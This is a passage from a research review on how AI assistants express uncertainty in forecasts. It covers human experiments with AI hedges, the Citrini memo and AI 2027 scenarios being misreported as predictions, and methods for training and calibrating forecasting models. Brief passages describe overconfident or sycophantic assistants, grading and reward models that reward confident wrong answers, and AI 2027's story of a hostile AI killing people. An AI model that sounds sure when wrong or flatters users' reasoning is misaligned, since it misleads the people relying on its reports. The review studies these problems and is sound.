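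The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recordings of such games played with GPT-4.1, which had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each move or step in. Each person saw one of five versions, which differed in the AI's message or in whether the board was visible.

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
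| Message with an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Describing the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and hardly affected acceptance of right ones. An assistant asked about the future can similarly state how it interpreted the question, for example "I've taken this to mean the overall US rate, in any month before July 2028." The user can then spot a misunderstanding, however confident the forecast sounds.

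The researchers then used their knowledge of the right pieces to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell significantly, from 59% to 34%. Overall, people who saw these hedges told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

A real assistant can't identify which of its answers are wrong. In the version based on the model's own uncertainty, hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant (p = 0.22). Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers did not test this drop for significance. Across all right moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.09).

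Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The model's own hedges were clearly worse than perfectly placed ones. Participants accepted right moves more often than wrong ones by 10 points with the model's hedges and by 37 points with the perfectly placed ones. But the difference between the model's hedges and a description with no hedges was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's hedges were worse than none. Participants also judged recorded moves, whereas in a live game they could have asked the AI a question and seen its reply.

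The model's hedges were also close to random. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. Its stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.50 on the moves in the study, which is no better than chance, and 0.65 on a larger set of moves. The result therefore provides little evidence about an assistant that is better at recognizing its own errors.

Models usually do better than this on factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and most of the AUROCs are between 0.70 and 0.85. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested were in this range, and matching hedges to the models' confidence helped readers. But the review gives an example in which a model could reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half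 of its correct answers. If the model hedged those answers instead, it would cast doubt on a lot of correct information.

An assistant can't hedge only the forecasts that will turn out wrong, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. It can only match the strength of its wording to the probability, so readers will doubt some events that do happen.

### People who forecast with an assistant's help

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how access to an assistant affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and where a US share index would close. They answered each question with a single number, not a probability.

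Two groups talked to GPT-4 Turbo. One group's model was prompted to follow the principles of superforecasting, and the other's was prompted to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. A control group used a much weaker model that did not give forecasts.

The average error, on a scale that makes the six questions comparable, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. The assistants reduced errors by 24% and 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.391).

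One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the errors were 0.67, 0.40 and 0.47, and the superforecasting assistant was significantly better than the overconfident one (p = 0.024). The researchers made this second comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence. They also departed from their plan by trimming extreme answers in all three groups, because a few huge numbers would otherwise have dominated the averages.

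Surprisingly, even an assistant with deliberately bad instructions helped. When the researchers asked it directly for forecasts, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and was further from the truth than the superforecasting assistant on all six questions. Yet people who used it had smaller errors on the share index and the number of commercial flights than people who used the superforecasting assistant. Evidently, either participants did more than copy its direct forecasts, or it gave them different numbers in conversation.

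*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't isolate why accuracy rose. Most people have no idea how many commercial flights there are in a day, so even a poor assistant may have helped by giving them a figure of roughly the right size. The control group had a weaker model and no forecasts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also can't show whether overconfident wording makes readers overconfident, because participants didn't report how sure they were.

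In Ming's (2026) pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, 77 people in Berkeley worked in teams of three on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each person gave an individual forecast as a probability. Some teams had help from one of four language models, and Ming sorted the people on those teams into three groups by how they had used the model.

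| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | 4 | 0.055 |
| Polymarket | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model came close to the market's accuracy, while the nine who used it to check a guess did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Ming reports that the second group used the model to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it. An assistant that readily agrees with its users could make this worse.

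Across the three groups combined, people with a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 for people without one. The models alone scored 0.055, so on average people made the forecasts much less accurate. Even those who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. As in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, a model's own forecasts are a poor guide to what people forecast after talking to it.

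These results are very uncertain. Ming classified people after the event, so the groups may differ in ability or effort as well as in how they used the model. People in a team also influence one another, and nine people could come from as few as three teams. The difference between the best group and the models alone was just short of significant (p = 0.06). Ming presents the study as preparation for a larger one that would assign people to different ways of working where possible.

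### How to compare forecasts, scenarios and assertions directly

None of these experiments shows readers the same claim about the future as a forecast, a scenario and an assertion. The closest is the comparison between "sure" and "not sure", but both phrases introduce an answer that the model presents as true. A scenario isn't presented as true, so it is unclear what it would mean for a reader to be confident that one is "correct".

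A direct test could start with about 20 resolvable questions for which a good forecasting system gives probabilities from 3% to 97%. Researchers would write several texts of about the same length for each question and randomly assign readers to one of them:

- a forecast that states the probability and gives reasons
- a story that ends with the event and begins with "Imagine that"
- the same story without those two words
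- a flat statement that the event will happen, with reasons
- a text on another subject, to show what readers believe without help

Readers would then estimate how likely the event is and say what probability they think the assistant would give. They would also say whether the assistant would have been wrong if the event didn't happen. The answer should be yes for the flat statement and no for the labelled story, so their answers would show whether they recognized the kind of statement they had read.

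Comparing the two versions of the story is the most informative, because only the label differs. If readers give the event the same probability after both, the label has not affected their beliefs, even if they can repeat it when asked. Higher estimates after a labelled story would not necessarily be a mistake, as in the Istanbul experiment.

Such an experiment needs more people than most of those above. Suppose readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumed figure), and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges one text, each group needs about

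2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 5)² ≈ 392

people, or nearly 2,000 for all five groups. Having each person judge several questions would reduce the number.

The questions have to include likely events as well as unlikely ones. If nearly all the events were unlikely, any wording that made readers more doubtful would appear to help, just as random hedges helped when half of the medical answers were wrong. Once the questions resolve, researchers could compare each group's Brier scores with those of readers who saw an unrelated text. They could also contact participants a week later and ask them to describe to a friend what they had read. This would show whether people remember the words "Imagine that" as long as they remember the crash.

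## Two published scenarios that were taken for predictions

Researchers running an experiment can make sure that readers see a story's label, but once a scenario is public, headline writers and traders choose which parts to repeat. This happened to two scenarios about AI that became famous in 2025 and 2026. The first came with an explicit statement that it wasn't a prediction. The second was partly a prediction, but newspapers confused its authors' most likely year with their median.

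### A memo dated June 2028

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a post called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The preface calls the memo that follows "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is dated 30 June 2028 and looks back on a disaster. It begins, "The unemployment rate printed 10.2% this morning", and adds that the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

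In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. Software companies then default on their loans, and homeowners with excellent credit struggle to pay their mortgages. The memo gives no probability for any of this. Citrini Research waits until the closing lines to remind readers that it is still February 2026 and to say that some of these events certainly won't happen.

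The memo mixes real and invented facts, all in the past tense. According to one passage, workers' share of US economic output fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and then to 46% by 2028. Only the 2028 figure is invented. The memo also contains invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and Reuters.

Low unemployment at the end of 2026 would not contradict the scenario, because in the memo the overall rate has still not surged by then.

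### How the label disappeared

The headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028" turned the story into a forecast. The article below it, Invezz's *Citrini research*, calls the memo a scenario but leaves out the statement that it isn't a prediction. The next day, Horner (2026) wrote in a market report, *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, that Citrini had "indicated" that AI could lead to 10% unemployment. This is technically accurate because it says "could", but "indicated" makes an invented number sound like a research finding.

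Even writers who understood that the memo was fiction used the word "predict" to describe it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls it "financial fiction" but later writes that "Citrini predicts a bloodbath in private credit". The economist Paul Krugman compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners despite reminders during the broadcast that it was a drama. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he also refers to what "Citrini Research predicts". People often use "predict" loosely for whatever a story or theory implies, so the word alone doesn't prove that a writer was confused. It can still mislead someone who reads only that sentence.

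Lichtenberg also treated part of the story as a claim about the present, writing that the essay "insists that software and consulting jobs are currently collapsing". He countered with figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertised jobs for software engineers rose 11% in the year to early 2026. In the memo, layoffs do begin in early 2026, but the sharp fall in job advertisements comes in November and December. Figures from February couldn't contradict that part, even if it had been a forecast.

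Keeping the scenario label takes only a word or two. Cointelegraph's headline *Fictional 2028 AI memo imagines mass layoffs and stablecoin adoption* does it with "fictional" and "imagines".

### Objections to the story

Lichtenberg's article reports that Frank Flight, a strategist at the large trading firm Citadel Securities, replied by mocking the idea that anyone could infer future job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario. The memo had not claimed such certainty, so this objection does not apply to it.

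Flight's economic objections are better, because the writer of a scenario still claims that each step could plausibly lead to the next. He argues that adoption of new technology usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He also argues that replacing office workers on the memo's scale would need far more computing power, which could raise its price until human labour was cheaper for some tasks. And the owners of AI would spend their profits, invest them or pay some in tax, so the money would stay in the economy.

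Krugman accepts that AI could quickly destroy some businesses, but he argues that higher productivity would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. In his view, AI could cause a recession only if the companies and workers it harmed were deeply in debt and had to cut their spending drastically, and he sees no evidence of that. The memo's long passages on software loans and mortgages are meant to show how this could happen. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the people and companies most exposed to AI owe, which economists can investigate without deciding whether the whole scenario is likely.

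### Share prices on 23 February

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.04%. Software shares fell 3.82% and IBM lost 13.15%, its worst day since 2000, according to *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards blames the panic on a "real" source, President Trump's response to a court ruling against his tariffs, and a "fictitious" one, the memo.

The day's losses had other causes too. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, explained them for the Associated Press without mentioning Citrini. Trump had announced he was raising a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in software had been hurting cybersecurity companies, and a snowstorm had hurt airlines by grounding thousands of flights. TheStreet Pro links IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement that its coding assistant could help modernize programs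 written in COBOL, an old language that many large organizations still use.

The memo names American Express as the card company hit hardest, and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) reports that American Express lost 7.2% after research warning of mass unemployment. That loss is better evidence that the memo had an effect than IBM's larger fall, because the memo doesn't mention IBM.

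The timing leaves it unclear whether the memo caused the dip. *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly, although the memo had been online since Sunday. It may have reached many traders only during the morning. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, had shared it on X. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) cautiously suggests that this was the first market dip caused partly by self-published fiction.

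Even if the memo had caused the entire fall, this wouldn't show that investors took it for a prediction. Suppose they believe that the crisis would cut the S&P 500's value by 38%, and that reading the memo raises their probability of the crisis by 2.7 percentage points. This lowers the index's expected value by

0.027 × 38% ≈ 1.03%

or about as much as it fell that day. Investors could make that adjustment while knowing perfectly well that the memo was fiction, because it had drawn their attention to a risk. They could also have overreacted, since experiments show that a detailed story can seem likelier than a plain statement of its outcome. Share prices can't distinguish these explanations.

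### Three conditions out of five

The prediction market Kalshi soon let people bet on whether "the Citrini scenario" would happen. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* gives the rules. The answer is yes if official releases published before July 2028 show at least three of these five results:

- monthly unemployment above 10%
- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 from its level when the contract was issued
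- a fall of more than 10% in a year in the Zillow index of home values for New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix
- a labour share of gross domestic income below 50% in the first release for any quarter
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier

The Kalshi market provides a resolvable question and a probability, both of which the memo lacked. Kalshi's own newsletter reported that traders at first put the chance at about one in ten and later at over 30%. On 14 June 2026 the price was 29%, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), an automated analysis whose own model gave 18.9%. Trading over the previous 24 hours totaled only $876, so the June price was weak evidence of what informed traders believed.

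However, the story doesn't meet all of the contract's conditions. In the story, the S&P 500 reaches about 8,000 in October 2026. A 38% fall from there leaves it at about 4,960, only 27% below its close of 6,838 two days before the Kalshi market opened, so the crash probably wouldn't meet the contract's 30% condition. The story does meet the conditions for unemployment and for home values, which fall 11% in San Francisco. Its labour share of 46% would presumably meet a third condition, although the memo measures it against a slightly different total. The memo gives no figure for consumer prices. If everything in it came true, the contract would only just resolve to yes.

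More importantly, the contract could resolve to yes without the story coming true, because none of the five conditions mentions AI. A banking crisis or a pandemic could cause mass unemployment and falling share and home prices. The labour-share condition might be met without any crisis, because employees' share of gross domestic income has been only a little over half in recent years. Only two more conditions would then be needed.

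The probability of an AI-driven crisis could therefore be much lower than 29%. The 29% was also not the probability of unemployment above 10%, since the contract could pay out if three of the other conditions were met. Kalshi's newsletter nevertheless concluded that the market made the threat look "more plausible than some may think". When a contract is named after a story, readers can easily mistake its price for the probability of the story.

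### AI 2027 and its most likely year

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to do nearly all programming in 2027 and then speeds up its own development. Within about a year it becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every mental task. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, developers slow down and make AI safer.

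The team didn't expect all this to happen in 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario launched, co-author Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was the most likely single year, or *mode*, in lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo's *median*, the date by which he thought the event was 50% likely to have happened, was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that there was a 20% chance of things going at least that fast.

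The difference between a mode and a median is easiest to see in a table. These probabilities are invented:

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% | 34% |
| 2028 | 18% | 52% |
| 2029 | 10% | 62% |
| 2030 | 7% | 69% |
| Later or never | 31% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2028. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster gives a 78% chance that the event won't happen in that year. Forecasts of new technology often look like this, because an invention can take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today.

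About nine months later, newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several mistakes in these articles. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode (the most likely year) with a new result calculated from median assumptions. They also credited Kokotajlo with a forecast on the group's website that used Lifland's assumptions. The group says that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. *Inc*'s headline claimed that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", but the deaths in the story come in 2030, and only in one ending.

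Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than these comparisons suggested. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental tasks moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded some months before its August release, Lifland said the most likely year for both of them was still around 2028 or 2029. Comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, with his new median, the end of 2030, makes the delay look about a year longer than comparing his two medians does.

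#### How much of the story was a prediction?

The newspapers had more reason to treat *AI 2027* as a prediction than to treat the Citrini memo as one. The summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel copied to a discussion forum, begins with "We predict" and calls the scenario "our best guess". Lifland calls it a "predictive scenario". The authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the main questions, such as when AI would overtake people and how governments would respond. They then had to add details they knew were individually improbable.

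Choosing the likeliest event at every step wouldn't have solved this problem. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

or 52%. The resulting story would be too uneventful. A realistic scenario needs some surprises, even though each particular surprise will probably not happen.

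Readers can't tell which parts of the story the authors would defend as forecasts. Lifland thinks there is perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would have the goals described in the story. He also thinks there is less than a 50% chance that an AI with goals contrary to ours would kill all humans, although the killing is probably the part people remember best.

#### Critics and a partial concession

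Some critics blamed the presentation, arguing that the graphs, footnotes and long research supplements made guesses look like established results, and that more disclaimers wouldn't help because the document's style contradicted them. Others questioned the choice of a year earlier than any main author's median. Lifland conceded that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at launch and that the forecasts relied on a lot of guesswork. But he defended them as among the best available, since nobody has enough data to avoid guessing.

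The AI Futures Project also admits that it didn't report its old medians or new modes very prominently. It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. In the podcast, Lifland called the title a "contributing factor" in the attention to 2027. He still thought the attention had done some good by persuading people that advanced AI could arrive soon.

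The authors had also tried to signal uncertainty by writing two endings. Lifland says they did this partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. But both versions of the story share the same events for most of 2027, so having two endings doesn't show readers that the date is uncertain.

### Which features outlast a label

| Feature | Citrini memo | *AI 2027* |
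|---|---|---|
| Label | In the preface and closing lines | "Best guess" scenario, introduced by "We predict" |
| Title | Names a crisis and its year | Names a year |
| Tense | Past | Present |
| Exact figures | Unemployment of 10.2%, a 38% fall in shares | Dates and rates of AI progress |
| Probabilities | None | In a side panel and supplements, with medians not prominent |

A label at the beginning of a document informs only the people who read the beginning. The *Wall Street Journal* put the Citrini memo at 7,000 words, and most of its sentences give no sign that they are fiction, so anyone who quotes one has to repeat the label.

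The memo's past tense is also a problem for anyone summarizing it. A headline published in 2026 can't say that unemployment "rose" in 2028, so the writer has to change the verb. Changing it to "will rise" turns the scenario into a forecast. "In the story, unemployment rises" is slightly longer but keeps the meaning.

The precision of the memo's 10.2% unemployment figure is not evidence that it is right. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) copied the memo's format and date to tell the opposite story, beginning with an equally precise but incompatible unemployment rate of 3.1%. Exact figures are easily repeated because they are short and newsworthy, and 10.2% looks like a measurement.

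Titles reach the most people, because people use them to refer to works they may not have read. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" sounds like the name of a historical event, and *AI 2027* sounds like a deadline. If nothing dramatic happens by the end of 2027, many people will probably say that *AI 2027* was wrong, even though its authors thought a later date more likely than not.

The lack of probabilities only partly explains why readers took these scenarios for predictions. The Citrini memo gave none, so journalists could report only its invented numbers. *AI 2027* came with numerical forecasts, but readers can miss a probability in a supplement as easily as a label in a preface, and newspapers still compared the wrong forecasts.

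These two cases can't show how much each feature matters. Both scenarios became famous, and nobody knows how many similar ones readers understood correctly. The two differ in length, subject and audience as well as in their labels, and nobody published either one without its label for comparison. Headlines show how journalists worded the claims, but not what their readers believed.

### When an assistant passes the story on

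An assistant that summarizes either text faces the same choices as a headline writer, and models are known to drop qualifications from summaries. In one published example, though, a model kept the qualification when asked, "What does Citrini Research predict about 2028?" Its answer, which lzwjava posted in *AI Driven Economic Collapse by 2028*, corrects the question's premise by explaining that the memo is a fictional scenario and "not a firm prediction". Octagon AI's automated page calls the collapse hypothetical in one place but elsewhere says that Citrini Research "projects" a crisis by 2028. The page is a published market analysis, not a conversation with an assistant, so it is only indirect evidence of what assistants tell their users.

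The memo's invented headlines could become more misleading with time. One of them, credited to Bloomberg and dated October 2026, describes the software company ServiceNow cutting 15% of its workforce. In February 2026, readers could tell from the date alone that it was fiction. By December, an assistant that finds the same line in a search could mistake it for a real past report, unless it reads the preface or checks whether Bloomberg published it.

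## Tests of training methods and answer formats

Developers can try to improve an assistant's answers about the future by training the model, by correcting its probabilities with a separate program, or by changing the format of the answer. Researchers have tested all three, but forecasting studies score only the probability and not the sentence around it, while studies of wording and layout mostly use factual questions.

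### Training on questions with known outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news. One of their examples asks whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model sees the question, the criteria (a written agreement counts, an informal understanding doesn't) and ten news summaries from before the forecast date. Training then works as follows:

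1. The model writes eight separate answers, each with some reasoning and a probability.
2. A program scores each probability against the outcome. The score is minus the squared error, so higher is better.
3. The program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each one.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
5. It repeats this for 200 rounds of 32 questions.

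Suppose the model gives three answers, 10%, 20% and 60%, about an event whose true chance is 20%. The table shows how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.273 | +0.127 | +0.047 |
| 20% | −0.103 | +0.097 | +0.057 |
| 60% | +0.377 | −0.223 | −0.103 |

If the event happens, this round pushes the model toward 60%, the worst of the three forecasts. The 20% answer gains the most only over many such questions.

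The standard version of this method, *group relative policy optimization*, also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the scores vary more when the event happens, so the division shrinks the effect of that rarer outcome. The 10% answer then gains more on average than the 20% answer (0.44 compared with 0.41), and the model learns to be overconfident. Turtel and colleagues left the division out. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the division. Dividing made the probabilities too extreme and the Brier scores worse, although the models picked the right outcome about as often.

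Training lowered the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' model on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165, and its calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Since 28.5% of the events happened, forecasting 28.5% for every question would have scored 0.204. Training therefore roughly doubled the model's advantage over that constant forecast.

The researchers also tried four other proper scoring rules. Training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, and almost the same Brier score. The logarithmic score also has the advantage of penalizing understated chances of rare events more heavily. Someone who believes an event has a 3% chance but says 0.1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0008, about 0.3% of the penalty for saying 50%. With the logarithmic score, the equivalent figure is about 11%. But the study gives no separate results for rare events, and small differences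 between the two rules changed from one training run to the next.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight Chinese model, to search an archive of dated news articles and forecast the same events on several dates. On events from March to May 2026, training lowered its score on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark, where lower is better, from 0.731 to 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624, and giving all answers equal probability scores 0.771. Training on only one date per event lowered the model's score less, to 0.668.

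To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. They also gave the same reader the articles that each model had found, and the trained model's articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training had mainly improved the model's ability to turn evidence into probabilities. The trained model still trailed Polymarket, whose probability for the actual outcome was typically about 1.5 times as high.

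Training on outcomes can also fail. When Levy trained small models on resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything. Rewarding them for matching current Polymarket prices worked better, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. However, this method doesn't reward a model for being more accurate than the market. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted using the standard-deviation step, which weakens this evidence against training on outcomes.

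Questions with many possible answers, such as "Who will win the World Cup?", cause a different problem, because the model chooses both the answer and its probability. If training uses only the Brier score, a model can avoid any penalty by naming a team that is certain to lose and giving it 0%. Naming a favorite with a 60% chance, and giving it 60%, brings an average penalty of 0.24. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a solution, which is to add a reward for right answers. If a right answer earns one point, the favorite scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average and the certain loser scores 0. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a combined reward of this kind produced more right answers than the Brier score alone, and equally good Brier scores.

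All of these methods train a model to give a probability when asked for one. None of the studies tested whether the trained model also gives one when a user simply asks, "Is a recession coming?"

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

A *calibrator* is a separate program that adjusts a model's forecasts, so it works even with models that only their developer can retrain. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built one from a small language model in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast, and returns a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0% to 100% is. The curve's mean becomes the new forecast, and a narrower curve means a firmer forecast.

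The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide its curves should be, because two curves with a mean of 60% fit the same outcomes equally well even if one has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the other of 20. The researchers therefore also trained it on how much forecasters on Metaculus disagreed and how much prices on Polymarket moved.

They compared the calibrator with two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which convert every stated probability using one fixed curve. They also included a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on outcomes. The table shows Brier scores on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and on 3,208 from Kalshi, a site the calibrator had not been trained on.

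| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, main test | Qwen3-32B, main test | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| Model trained on outcomes | | 0.137 | 0.258 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.228 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator improved the score by 0.021, but either fixed curve improved it by 0.017. The Kalshi results are better evidence for the calibrator, which also takes the question as input, because it improved those forecasts while both fixed curves made them worse.

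The average human forecast scored 0.061 on the main test, much better than any model. The comparison exaggerates people's advantage, because the Polymarket figures include prices from late in a question's trading period, when traders knew more.

These results don't show whether training or a calibrator is the better use of resources. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing them with the same data, model and computing budget, which Dai and colleagues did not do. Developers can also use both methods. Adding the calibrator to the trained Qwen model improved its main-test score from 0.137 to 0.132.

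The width of the curve predicted the size of forecasting errors better than the models' stated confidence did. An assistant could therefore use it to distinguish a firm 60% estimate from a tentative one, as intelligence analysts try to do. The researchers did not test whether readers would understand the difference.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Developers also train and compare models on factual questions, and the usual grading discourages models from admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

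They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.75/0.25 = 3, and an abstention earns 0. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The average score is positive only when p, the chance that the answer is right, is above 75%. It is 0.6 when p is 90% and −0.6 when p is 60%.

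The rule is less suitable for forecasts. A flat "no" to the unemployment question has a 97% chance of being right and earns 0.88 points on average, so the rule rewards an answer that omits the 3% chance of being wrong. With a 99% threshold, the penalty is 99 points and "I don't know" is the best choice, but that answer omits the probability too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores degrees of uncertainty. Their rule can discourage an assistant from inventing last month's unemployment rate, but forecasts of next year's rate need a proper scoring rule.

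Telling a model to abstain below a stated confidence threshold often has little effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that raising the threshold barely changed how often open models abstained, and that the way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told Gemma 3 27B to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold. It abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

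Developers can instead build the penalty into training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The researchers caution that such a rule only provides an incentive and doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

Another pressure against hedging comes from *reward models*, programs that stand in for human raters during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how five of them scored wrong answers to school mathematics problems with and without an expression of doubt. The models scored the doubtful version higher only 1% to 27% of the time. A correction to the models raised this to between 46% and 66%. Training an assistant with the uncorrected versions would teach it to sound sure when it is wrong.

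### Training that matches words to the model's own uncertainty

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge without telling them which answers were right, a method they call *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*. They had a model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times and, for each answer, calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They used a table to convert this share into a hedge. For example, if seven of the nine did not contradict an answer (78%), the hedge was "quite likely". Another language model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the results.

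The success score is 1 if the wording always matches the model's consistency and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its share of right answers fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. Training on one set of questions also worked on two others, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77.

The trained model's answers can read strangely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. The trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. That answer is more honest, but "I don't know" would be more helpful.

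Eikema and colleagues warn that their method doesn't stop a model from being "confidently wrong". A model that has learned a false birth date may repeat it in all ten answers, and the training then teaches it to call that date certain.

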